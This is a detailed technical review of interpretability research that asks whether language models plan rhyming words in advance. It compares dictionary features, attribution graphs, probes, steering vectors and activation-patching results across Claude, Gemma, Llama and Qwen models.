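Replacing every MLP with its reconstruction gives a "replacement model". Ameisen and colleagues built one from their largest dictionary for an 18-layer model, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They chose prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so that easy tokens wouldn't inflate the figure.

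### What they cost, and which are open

The cross-layer design needs many more parameters than the per-layer design. In a model with 26 layers, there are 351 pairs of a reading layer and a writing layer, and each pair needs its own decoder matrix. For Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features per layer, the decoders have about 13 billion parameters, several times as many as the model itself. Per-layer transcoders of the same size need about 1 billion decoder parameters.

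Maar and colleagues note that training a dictionary for a model of modest size takes days on a high-end H100 graphics processor, which was one reason they relied on simpler methods. Ameisen and colleagues think the training is worthwhile because a dictionary can serve many studies, but they say that per-layer transcoders, or even plain neurons, also give useful results. Their own cross-layer transcoders had up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neither model is open, so outside researchers must use dictionaries for other models.

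Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024, with JumpReLU sparse autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, has sparse autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Llama Scope has sparse autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) used open cross-layer transcoders for two models. Those for Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 or 98,304 features per layer, and those for Llama 3.2 1B have 32,768. Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer ReLU transcoders, each with 163,840 features, for the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They had none for Qwen3-32B, so they could study only that model's behaviour. They recommend 3 terabytes of disk space for repeating their experiments.

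The software for this work is now easier to get than the dictionaries. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library that builds graphs of feature interactions for open models and lets users change feature activations. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, hosts the graphs and has published replications by researchers from several laboratories.

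Even a ready-made dictionary has to be applied to vectors from the right place in the model. An exploratory analysis in an early version of Jacopin's code used vectors from after the MLP, although the transcoder was designed for vectors from before it. Jacopin's correction of July 2026 describes the resulting activations as artifacts. This mistake produces no error message, because a feature always returns some number.

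### Searching by the words a feature promotes

The quickest search compares a feature's decoder vector, which is the direction the feature writes, with the vectors for the tokens in the vocabulary. It takes the closest token as the word that the feature promotes, and doesn't use the text that activates the feature.

Jacopin applied this to the smaller dictionary for Gemma 2 2B in three steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between all 425,984 features' decoder vectors and all 256,768 token embeddings. This is about 109 billion comparisons, which Jacopin ran in batches on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.
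2. Keep a feature only if its closest token is a whole English word, rather than a fragment, a punctuation mark or a word in another language. This left 287 features, about one in 1,500.
3. Look up each word in the Carnegie Mellon pronouncing dictionary, and group words that share their stressed vowel and every sound after it. Keep groups of at least two words in which every cosine is at least 0.3. This left 98 words in 35 groups.

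One group contains features for "found", "round", "around" and "ground". The same procedure on Llama 3.2 1B kept 79 of 524,288 features, which gave 28 words in 12 groups.

The procedure can't establish Jacopin's conclusion that these features encode neighbourhoods of sound rather than meaning. It finds features for single words, and the pronouncing dictionary then groups those words by sound. Any list of a few hundred common English words would contain groups that rhyme, whatever the model had learned. "Found" and "ground" have separate features, and nothing in the scan shows that either feature responds to the sound the words share.

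A larger limitation is that the scan never runs the model on any text. It finds features that would promote "around" if they were active, but doesn't show where they become active. A feature that is active only when "around" is the next token isn't a future-word feature. Jacopin also looked for features that were active at the position under study and pointed towards a chosen target word, and found few or none for each word.

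The search can also miss features. In Anthropic's carrot couplet, the "rabbit" feature at the newline acts largely through other features near the end of the line. A feature like that doesn't need to point towards the token "rabbit", as long as later parts of the network can use its output.

A feature may promote the right word in the wrong sense. Jacopin searched all 2,555,904 features in the larger Gemma dictionary for programming and cooking terms. The search found 1,883 matches for programming and 628 for cooking, all of which Jacopin judged to be false. For example, the "stock" feature also promotes "market", so it relates more to shares than to cooking.

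### Searching by the texts that activate it

The other approach looks at the text that activates a feature. Researchers run the model and dictionary over a large collection of text and save the passages in which each feature is most active. If the top ten passages for a feature are all about accountants, the feature probably has something to do with accountants.

Hanna and Ameisen combined this with the output search. For "Someone who handles financial records is", they counted a feature as relevant to planning if it met two conditions:

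- It is active at the last token of the prompt, "is".
- It promotes the planned word or its beginning, such as "acc", *or* the planned word occurs in at least five of its ten top-activating texts.

Hanna and Ameisen found that their planning features represent the planned word and aren't specific to planning. The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues found in one of Claude's poems also fires on the word "green" in many other contexts, including misspellings. A future-word feature therefore appears to be an ordinary word feature that becomes active before the word is written. This makes the search easier, because ordinary text is enough to identify the feature, but it also means that the texts that activate a feature most strongly can't show whether it is ever part of a plan.

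The five-of-ten rule is less reliable for common words, because an unrelated feature is more likely to pass it by chance. If a text counts whenever the word occurs anywhere in it, such a feature passes about 0.16% of the time when one text in ten contains the word, and 15% of the time when three in ten do. "Accountant" is rare enough to make a chance pass unlikely, but the digit "1", the planned word in some of Hanna and Ameisen's other prompts, may not be. However, they report that the rule found much the same features as their search by hand.

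The rule also depends on searching for the planned word in the right language. In the Spanish prompts, the model had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun such as "pulpo" (octopus). The features found there fire on the English word, although English nouns have no grammatical gender, so a search for "pulpo" in the top texts could miss them.

Rhyme sounds needed a separate rule, because Qwen3 has no single feature for a sound such as "-ayed". It uses one feature for the vowel and another for the final "d". The texts that activate such features most strongly have little in common except a few letters, so Hanna and Ameisen looked at the ten tokens on which each feature was most active. They accepted a feature if:

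- the tokens were short, with fewer than five characters;
- no word accounted for more than five of the ten; and
- at least seven began with the same vowel or ended with the same consonant.

They consider this rule fairly precise but say it finds only a moderate share of the relevant features. The rule uses spelling as a stand-in for sound, and English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation. "At", "all" and "art" begin with the same letter but have different vowels in most accents. The rule might therefore accept a feature for short words beginning with "a" but miss one that fires equally on "ai", "ey" and "eigh", which can all spell the same vowel.

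### Tracing back from the later word

Both searches so far require the researcher to know which position to examine. An attribution graph doesn't, because it traces a word the model produced back to the features that contributed to it, across all earlier layers and positions.

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to study the carrot couplet. The graph traced "rabbit" back to the newline before the second line, though the researchers had expected the model to improvise. Features on "it", at the end of "grab it", activated features for the rhyme sound, and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written the second line. These word features contributed to "say rabbit" features at the last position, which promoted the word "rabbit".

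The algorithm, as Ameisen and colleagues developed it and Hanna and Ameisen applied it, has these steps:

1. **Run the model on the text up to the later word.** Record the attention patterns, the normalisation factors, and the input and output of every MLP.
2. **Replace each MLP with its transcoder.** Add an error term, the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. With these terms, the replacement produces exactly the same output as the original model on this text.
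3. **Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors.** Treat them as constants. Attention heads still carry information between positions, but they give each position the same weight as in the original run. Each feature's input is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network.
4. **Choose the outputs to explain.** For an ordinary prompt, Hanna and Ameisen took as many of the likeliest next tokens as they needed to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. For couplets, they started from the rhyming word.
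5. **Compute the direct effects on each output.** Start from the output's unembedding vector, minus the average over the vocabulary, and pass it backwards through the frozen network. Its product with what an earlier feature writes gives the size of that feature's contribution.
6. **Repeat this for the features.** Start now from each feature's encoder vector to find what activated it. Hanna and Ameisen did this for at most the 7,500 most influential features.
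7. **Prune the graph.** Hanna and Ameisen kept the top nodes that together account for 80% of the influence on the output, and the connections that account for 98%.
8. **Label and group the remaining features by hand.**

The nodes of the finished graph are input tokens, active features, error terms and output tokens. The strength of a connection from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

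where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear paths between the two, either along the residual stream or through attention heads.

Suppose the "rabbit" feature at the newline has an activation of 4, and an attention head at the last position gives the newline a weight of 0.25. The head transforms the feature's decoder vector, and the dot product of the result with the encoder vector of "say rabbit" is 0.8. The connection between the two features has a strength of $4\times0.25\times0.8=0.8$. If a feature for hunger adds 0.5 and an error term subtracts 0.2, "say rabbit" receives a total of 1.1.

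According to Ameisen and colleagues, around a hundred features are active at each token, so even a short prompt can have millions of connections. With their default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Hanna and Ameisen report that the computation takes a few seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

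**Error nodes** show how much the dictionary has missed but don't identify what it missed. They have no incoming connections, so influence can't be traced back past them. If the transcoder failed to capture Claude's representation of "rabbit" at the newline, that representation's influence would run through error nodes and nobody would recognise it as a planned word. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in about half of the poems they examined. They say that the dictionary may lack the right features for the others, or that the model may not always plan.

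Freezing the attention weights hides why the head attended where it did. In the numerical example, suppose that a "near the end of the line" feature had raised the head's attention to the newline from 0.05 to 0.25. Without that feature, "rabbit" would have contributed 0.16, and "say rabbit" would have received 0.46 instead of 1.1. The graph doesn't show this effect of the end-of-line feature because it holds the weight fixed at 0.25.

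The gap matters for rhymes because a model that has a rhyme ready must still retrieve it at the right moment. Hanna and Ameisen found that in Qwen3, features marking the approach of a line's end cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound, but they had to test this separately. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the model is given the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the opening "N" of its acronym, and completes it with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in their graph, and they suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends.

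*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by explaining attention patterns in terms of features and adding the explanation to the graph. The graphs of the carrot couplet and the Qwen3 couplets don't include this explanation.

Graphs also take a lot of human judgement. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and present their published cases as successes, not as a representative sample. Because the replacement model can match the original model's output while computing it differently, a graph is a hypothesis that must be tested by changing the features in the original model.

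Hanna and Ameisen also searched their couplet graphs for candidate features that promote the rhyming word and become active before the model writes it. In Qwen3-14B, they found a "say night" feature that was active before the phrase "in the night". Such features occurred in only a small minority of couplets, and they prepare for a short phrase rather than a whole line.

### Comparing two positions

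Maar and colleagues describe a simpler comparison that doesn't need a graph or a transcoder. Feature 5862 in a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B tends to fire on words that rhyme with "night". In a couplet with this rhyme, it fires on the last word of the first line and on the newline that follows, but not on the newline after the second line. This pattern was systematic across 100 sampled couplets.

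The procedure is to find a feature for the rhyme family and compare its activation at two positions that differ, as far as possible, only in whether a rhyme is still to come. The two newlines make a good pair because they are the same kind of token and each follows a word that rhymes with "night". If the feature represented only the word before the newline, it should fire on both.

Feature 63080 at layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B also fires on words that rhyme with "night", but on the following newline it is no more active than on words from a different rhyme family. This agrees with Maar and colleagues' finding that steering at the newline works in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama.

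The contrast rules out simple echoing in Gemma, but feature 5862 represents only a rhyme family, so its activation isn't enough to conclude that the model has chosen a word. The negative result in Llama covers only one feature at one layer, so another feature may still represent the rhyme at the newline.

A broader version of this search would compare all features at once. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. They averaged each feature's activation for each character count and selected the features whose averages varied most. Ten features stood out, each active over a certain range of counts. For couplets, one could average each feature's activation at the first newline for each rhyme family and subtract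 its average at the second newline.

### How dictionaries compare with probes

A feature's encoder is a kind of linear probe followed by a threshold, but it is trained to help reconstruct the model's activations rather than to predict a label the researcher chose.

In the line-break study, Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the behaviour with probes and patching alone, partly to test whether features were useful, and made little progress. Looking back, they say their probes targeted quantities, such as a fusion of the current position and the line width, that differed from those the model represents cleanly. They then learned from the features and the attribution graph which quantities to study: the number of characters in the line so far, the width of the line and the number of characters remaining.

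The graph also contained features for the planned next word. The model has to represent that word's approximate length to determine whether it fits on the line. If it doesn't fit, the model writes a line break first, and the planned word comes at distance 2. This short look-ahead is like choosing "an" before "accountant", and someone studying line breaks might not have thought to train a probe for it.

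Once Gurnee and colleagues knew what to look for, a linear probe on the state after layer 1 could predict the number of characters in the line with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. They also found that the average states follow a twisting curve, and they needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation. The probe's high score was therefore misleading about how the model stores the number, because a successful linear probe suggests that the count increases along a single direction.

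A weakness of dictionaries is that they split one quantity into many features, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". Ten features represent a single count, and in Qwen3, separate features represent the vowel and final consonant of "-ayed". A researcher who already suspects that the model represents a rhyme family can instead train one probe for it and get a single score, without having to combine features.

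A dictionary can also lack the relevant features. Jacopin found none for programming types such as "bool" or "dict" among the 2.5 million features of the larger Gemma dictionary, but points out that the model may still plan when writing code, in ways that the dictionary doesn't separate into features. A probe could test this directly, given labelled examples. Hanna and Ameisen agree that probes can be used to study planning, but object that each new task needs new probes and that probes give less detail about the mechanism.

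Sparse dictionaries are most useful for finding future words when researchers don't yet know where or in what form the model stores them. Once an attribution graph has suggested a position and a quantity to look for, a probe with proper controls can measure how reliably the information is present there across hundreds of texts. Doing the same with graphs takes far more work because researchers must label them by hand.

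## Testing whether the representation causes the later word

Researchers test whether a representation of "rabbit" in the model's state at a line break causes the next line to end in "rabbit" by changing that state and letting the model write. The best-known experiment used Claude 3.5 Haiku. In later experiments on open models, results have differed on which token position matters.

### Suppressing "rabbit" and injecting "green"

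According to the attribution graph of the carrot couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline help produce the last word of the second line, seven words later. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing features at the newline while Claude ran. They suppressed features for planned words and rhyme sounds, and injected features for other words and sounds. These changes strongly affected the probability of the final word.

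They also let Claude write the whole second line again, drawing 500 samples for each change. With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude could end the line in "habit" instead. With a "green" feature injected, it wrote a line ending in "green", even though that doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes this line as sensible but no longer rhyming.

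Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence about how Claude normally writes than injecting "green", because suppression changes the ending only if the ending depended on something already at the newline. Injection shows that Claude will write towards a word placed at the newline, but the newline might not normally contain such a word.

However, Lindsey and colleagues usually inhibit a feature by clamping it to a negative multiple of its original value, which does more than remove it. Suppose the "rabbit" feature has an activation of 4 at the newline. Setting it to zero subtracts 4 times the feature's decoder vector, while clamping it to −4 subtracts 8 times that vector. Feature activations are never negative in normal operation, so clamping to −4 also pushes Claude away from "rabbit".

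The researchers used the same couplet to test which position mattered. One token at a time, they suppressed the representations of "rabbit" and "habit", strengthened that of "green", and recorded the probability of a different final word. Only the change at the newline had any effect.

This result is strong evidence that the newline has a special role for these features, but it doesn't show that the other positions are irrelevant to the rhyme. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the newline, so there was nothing to suppress elsewhere. The "green" feature represents a word rather than a sound like the one supplied by the state at "grab it". Replacing that sound might well have changed the ending, but this test didn't include that replacement.

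Changing the planned word also changed the words before it. When Lindsey and colleagues traced what led Claude to write "like", they found the same "rabbit" features at the newline. The "rabbit" features promoted comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a transition that suited "habit". The effect on "like" is evidence of backward planning, although it comes from a single couplet.

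In a broader test on a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected either "rabbit" or "green" and report that Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," Claude normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". It wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when they injected "green", and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" when they injected "rabbit".

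If each poem contributed one line per injected word, 70% is 35 lines out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%. The count is less clear because one of the published successes ends in a related word, not the injected one. After a first line about rain, injecting "rabbit" produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", so the feature may represent the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

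The 70% also doesn't measure how often Claude plans. The experimenter supplies the plan, so injection can succeed even in a poem where Claude would not have planned. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated.

### Steering towards a rhyme family

Maar and colleagues wanted a test that needs no dictionary and works on many models. They chose ten rhyme families and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each, 85 for building steering vectors and 20 for testing. To steer from family 1 (say, words like "sick") to family 2 (words like "pain"), they used the difference between the average hidden states:

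$$s_{1\to2}^{(l,i)}=m\left(\frac{1}{85}\sum_{p\in P_2}x_i^{(l)}(p)-\frac{1}{85}\sum_{p\in P_1}x_i^{(l)}(p)\right)$$

$P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two sets of 85 lines, $x_i^{(l)}(p)$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $i$ for line $p$, and the multiplier $m$ is 1.5. They added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and the model then generated the second line. For each of 20 pairs of families, they sampled 50 lines from each of the 20 test prompts and counted how many ended with a word from the target family.

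They ran this on 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering at the last word worked in all of them, usually in the lower layers. It produced the target rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct rhyme, with the clear exceptions of the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly anyway.

For example, given "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

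Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it was slightly less effective than steering at the last word.

Maar and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence of forward planning. They reason that changing the state at a position could not predictably alter the later word unless that position represented the later word. That reasoning doesn't hold for the last word of the first line. The rhyme depends on that word, so changing its state from one like "brick" to one like "rain" is much like changing the prompt. A model that doesn't plan would still attend back to the altered state at the end of the second line and rhyme with the new sound.

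A successful change at the newline is more informative because the newline has no sound of its own. Any rhyme information there must have come from elsewhere, and the model must have a way of using it.

Even at the newline, the evidence is mostly about rhyme families. Maar and colleagues also tried to steer between two specific words, "night" and "light". They built the steering vectors from a handful of first lines that made one of the two endings very likely, and tested them on the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Over 500 samples, steering changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge with model size. The weaker effect in Gemma 2 9B might also be due to a poor vector, since they used so few training lines and only one test prompt.

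The researchers traced how the rhyme information travels in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Throughout the second line, two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline. To test these heads, the researchers steered the model at the newline and saved the heads' outputs. They then ran the model without steering, replacing the heads' outputs with the saved ones.

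In one test, the first line ended in "brick". The second line had reached "enduring", after which the unsteered model favoured "every trick" and the steered model "sun and rain". The score for the first token of the steered phrase, minus the score for the first token of the other, was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. Replacing only the two heads' outputs gave 4.61, so they recovered

$$\frac{4.61-(-2.6)}{5.48-(-2.6)}=0.89$$

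of the effect. In the other three couplets, they recovered between 59% and 93%. These four examples show a route from the newline to words in the middle of the next line, but only while the model is steered.

### A hand-off in Gemma 3 27B

Ma and Rui replaced hidden states instead of adding vectors to them. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They ran the model on the "fright" prompt, replaced its state at one position and layer with the state from the "fear" prompt, and counted how often the line it generated rhymed with "fear". One of these lines ended "and hoped that someone would appear". They tested each layer with five pairs of prompts and 20 samples per pair.

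In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the last word was very effective in the early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62. At about the same depth, replacing the state at the newline began to work, and at layer 33 it redirected 63% of lines (95% interval 48% to 78%). The rates for the five pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

In what Ma and Rui call a hand-off, attention copies the rhyme information to the newline by the middle of the network, and later computation uses that copy.

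No other model showed this. When they replaced the states at all layers at once, the results for the largest models and for the next-largest Gemma were:

| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B had a newline rate above 7%, even though the probes had also decoded the rhyme at the newline in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

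Ma and Rui also tested whether the disturbance itself was producing the new rhymes. They inserted either a vector of zeros or a state from a sentence about the weather at the last word, and neither produced the target rhyme more than occasionally. They report these controls only for the last word, not for the newline. However, replacing the state at the comma before Gemma's newline had almost no effect, which is some evidence that disturbance alone doesn't explain the newline results either.

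To find out how information about the rhyme reaches the newline, they ranked the attention heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the newline to the last word. The top three put at least 95% of their attention on that word. Replacing the output of any one head, or of the top three together, had no effect. Replacing the outputs of the top five redirected 46% of lines, which is 73% of the effect of replacing the whole state.

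A stricter test isolated the route through these heads:

1. Run the "fright" prompt with only the last word's state replaced by the one from "fear". Save what each of the five heads writes at the newline.
2. Run the "fright" prompt normally, but insert the saved outputs at the newline.

The only information about "fear" is now what the heads copied from the last word. That information redirected 57% of lines, about 90% of the full effect. Randomly chosen heads redirected none. The 90% is a rough estimate because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, and Ma and Rui report that its interval extends past 100%.

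Ma and Rui also replaced the outputs of MLP layers at the newline, which had no effect however many layers they replaced. If the model computed candidate words such as "night" at the newline, one might expect the MLPs to contribute, as the transcoder features for "rabbit" and "habit" did in Claude. The result is easier to explain if the newline mainly holds a copy of the first line's rhyme sound and Gemma-3-27B has not yet chosen a word that fits it.

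As a cross-check, Ma and Rui steered with average differences, using ten rhyme families. Steering at the newline in Gemma-3-27B produced the target rhyme 85% to 95% of the time between layers 30 and 40. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it did no better than noise. Results from two methods and two separate groups of researchers thus indicate that the newline matters in Gemma-3-27B.

### Injection just before the rhyme

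Jacopin tried to repeat the test by position on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using features from open cross-layer transcoders. Gemma 2 2B produced no rhymes from a single line but rhymed 78% of the time after an example couplet, so Jacopin used four-line poems with the last word missing as prompts. In one, the first two lines end in "night" and "light" and the third ends in "about", so a rhyming fourth line would end in a word like "shout".

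Jacopin suppressed the features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around", at one token position at a time. The probability of "around" rose to 0.457 when the intervention was at the final prompt token, but stayed near 0.00000005 at every other position. In Llama, a similar test raised the probability of "that" to 0.777.

The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the Claude result. In both cases, steering had an effect at only one position. In Claude that position was the newline, several words before the rhyme, but here it is the last token before the rhyme, so the injected word is the next token. Steering at this point cannot demonstrate planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, which requires a distance of at least 2.

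In a July 2026 revision, Jacopin corrects the claim and reports that the newline has no causal effect in these models. The only finding that replicated was that the effect is concentrated at one position. Jacopin also replaces the term "planning site" with "commitment site".

Jacopin's comparison of success rates is misleading too. Jacopin says that the 62% to 85% of tests that peaked at the final token match the roughly 70% reported for Claude. But the Claude figure is the share of lines that ended in the injected word, while Jacopin's is the share of tests in which the highest probability fell at the final token, however small that probability was. In the main Gemma sweep, only 9 of 136 tests gave the injected word a probability of 0.1 or more.

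*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the follow-up experiments, which add two small Qwen3 models and more transcoders, for seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. The effect peaked at the final prompt token in six combinations and one token earlier in the seventh. The probabilities became large enough to change the text noticeably only in the original Gemma and Llama combinations.

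The follow-up also tested whether this location is specific to rhyming. Jacopin replaced the injected feature with ten random ones and measured the probability of the word that each random feature promotes. This probability peaked at the final token for all ten features in Gemma and nine of ten in Llama. The final token is therefore where a feature that promotes a word has the most direct route to the output, whether or not the word rhymes. The real rhyme features had larger effects than the random ones. In Gemma, the best random feature raised the probability of its word to 0.0000036, compared with 0.48 for "around".

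One objection to the null result at the newline is that the prompts left almost nothing to plan, because the last line was already written except for its final word. Jacopin therefore ended the prompt at the newline and had the models write the whole line while steering at the newline. In one set of 720 lines, 703 began with the injected word, but the rhyme at the end didn't change.

Jacopin found features by searching for decoder vectors that point towards a word, which favours features that make the model output the word immediately. In the Claude experiment, Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing a rhyme back to the newline. Injecting "green" in Claude changed the end of the line, whereas injecting a word in Jacopin's models changed the beginning. As Jacopin acknowledges, this test would miss a plan stored in features that the decoder search did not find.

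The last experiment avoids the problem because it needs no features. Jacopin replaced the whole newline state, at every layer, with the state from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines (0.9%), compared with 4 (0.3%) without the replacement. This effect is far smaller than in Gemma-3-27B. The result supports the July correction much more directly than the feature injections do. Jacopin thinks the null results limit where the Claude finding applies but don't refute it.

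### Where the studies agree and disagree

| Study | Models | Method | Position that worked | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress planned-word features and inject another | Newline | Injected word ended the line in 70% of cases over 25 poems |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Add the average difference between two rhyme families | Last word in all; newline clearly in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Target rhyme about as frequent as normal rhyming in most models |
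| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | Replace one hidden state | Last word in most; newline only in Gemma-3-27B | 63% of lines redirected at the newline, layer 33 |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Suppress a rhyme family's features and inject one word's | Final prompt token | Probability of the injected word up to 0.457 and 0.777 in the worked examples |

The results conflict less than the column of positions suggests. All three studies of open models found that the newline has little or no effect on the rhyme in small models, and the two that tested Gemma 3 27B found a large effect in that model. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2 9B, so their statement that only one model uses the newline doesn't contradict Maar and colleagues' second example.

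The results for the last word also don't contradict the Claude study. Lindsey and colleagues injected a word feature at each position, whereas Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui changed the rhyme sound at the word that supplies it. It would be surprising if that change had no effect in a model that can rhyme. The last word can be called a planning site if the term covers any position where a change alters the later word, but the result is equally compatible with a model that looks up the rhyme at the end of the line.

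Jacopin's final prompt token is a third kind of position. The other researchers intervened at the boundary between the lines and then let the model write towards a rhyme. In Jacopin's main tests, the prompt already contained the rest of the line, and the tests measured the probability of one next word. They locate the position where a feature can most easily control the output.

The studies also have different criteria for success. The Claude study and Jacopin's work tested individual words, while the other two mainly tested rhyme families. A newline state that contains only the sound of "night" could pass Ma and Rui's test, because any rhyme with "night" counts, but it would fail a test that required the word "light". So the strong newline effect in Gemma 3 27B confirms that some open models use this position to control a rhyme, but not that they select a word there as Claude appears to.

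It is unclear why so few models use the newline. Size alone doesn't explain it, since steering at the newline works in Gemma 2 9B, but replacing the state there does nothing in Gemma-3-12B and almost nothing in Llama-3.1-70B. Tokenisation might matter, because Gemma treats a comma and the following newline as two tokens, while the other two families merge them. However, Gemma-3-12B has the same separate newline token as Gemma-3-27B and doesn't use it. Differences in training may be responsible, but none of these studies tested that.

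### Steering that failed in one study and worked in another

Before finding the features used in the position tests on Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin tried six other methods of redirecting the rhyme. None produced the target word. Jacopin concluded that methods that work on the residual stream cannot detect planning and that only transcoder features reveal it. These failures seem to contradict the results of Maar and colleagues, who steered the residual stream successfully in every model they tested.

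The six methods are a poor basis for that conclusion. According to the paper's own appendix, four of them inject transcoder features, selected by how strongly they activate, by how closely they point towards the target word, or by both. They show that Jacopin's earlier ways of choosing features failed, and say little about doing without a transcoder. The remaining two are close to what the other researchers did:

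- Jacopin added average differences between rhyme groups, over 120 pairs of groups, seven strengths and three samples each. None of the 2,520 trials produced the target.
- Jacopin replaced the hidden state with the one from a prompt that leads naturally to the target rhyme. This lowered the score of the model's usual word by 9.72, a large change, but the target never became the most likely word.

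Jacopin offers two explanations. First, an attempt with any of the six methods counted as a success only if the target word became the model's top prediction, whereas the later tests measured the word's probability. Raising that probability from 0.00000001 to 0.48 may count as a failure by the stricter standard. Second, the six methods injected a new rhyme without suppressing the old one.

The change of measurement is a convincing explanation, but the lack of suppression is less convincing. The average-difference method already counteracts the old rhyme by subtracting its average. And in Jacopin's first set of 47 Llama tests, 36 used injection without suppression, yet 40 of the 47 peaked at the final token.

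The position probably matters more. Maar and colleagues had the most success at the last word of the first line, in the lower layers, where the rhyme sound enters the network. Jacopin steered at what the paper called the planning site, which the July revision identifies as the final prompt token. Maar and colleagues also counted a sampled line as a success if it ended in any word from the target family, and they got much weaker effects when they tried to choose between "night" and "light". Jacopin's failures are therefore compatible with their success.

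After the last layer, the hidden state at the final token completely determines the next-word prediction. If a researcher replaces that state with one from a prompt whose most likely next word is the target, the model must predict the target. A rate of zero therefore means either that Jacopin replaced hidden states only in earlier layers or that the other prompt's top prediction wasn't the target. Neither explanation implies that the residual stream lacks the information.

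In the July revision, Jacopin limits the claim to the six methods tested and cites Maar and colleagues as the reason. A simple direct comparison would be to add their vectors at "about" in Jacopin's poem and count how many of Gemma 2 2B's endings belong to the new rhyme family.

### How an intervention can create or hide a plan

The most obvious danger is injecting features too strongly. In another experiment on Claude, Lindsey and colleagues made the model give a synonym instead of an antonym, but had to inject the synonym features at six times their natural activation. Jacopin points out that they don't document the strength they used for the poems. In Jacopin's own seven combinations, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25. In one of these combinations, swapping one injected feature for another changed the effect from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of 33,860. A researcher who tries many strengths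 and features and reports the best may find a setting that the model never reaches by itself.

Average differences can overshoot in a similar way. On an axis with the average state for "sick" at 0 and the average for "pain" at 1, steering with $m=1.5$ moves the state of a typical "sick" line to 1.5. If a later attention head responds only above 1.3, this state will activate it, although a typical "pain" line never does. The experiment would then show what the head can do but would be misleading about what it normally does. Maar and colleagues report that a multiplier of 1 often works too, which makes overshooting a less likely explanation for their results, but they found the effect more consistent at 1.5 or 2.

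Injecting a feature can also create the behaviour it was meant to reveal. In all seven of Jacopin's combinations, the suppressed and injected features were inactive at the final prompt token. There was therefore no active plan to suppress there, and the injection added a direction that promotes the target word. The intervention caused the jump in the word's probability, but this is not evidence that the model had represented the word at that position.

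Agreement between an attribution graph and an intervention can be partly guaranteed by the method. Lindsey and colleagues hold features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph, whatever the model would otherwise have done. They therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's output, such as a line that ends in "habit".

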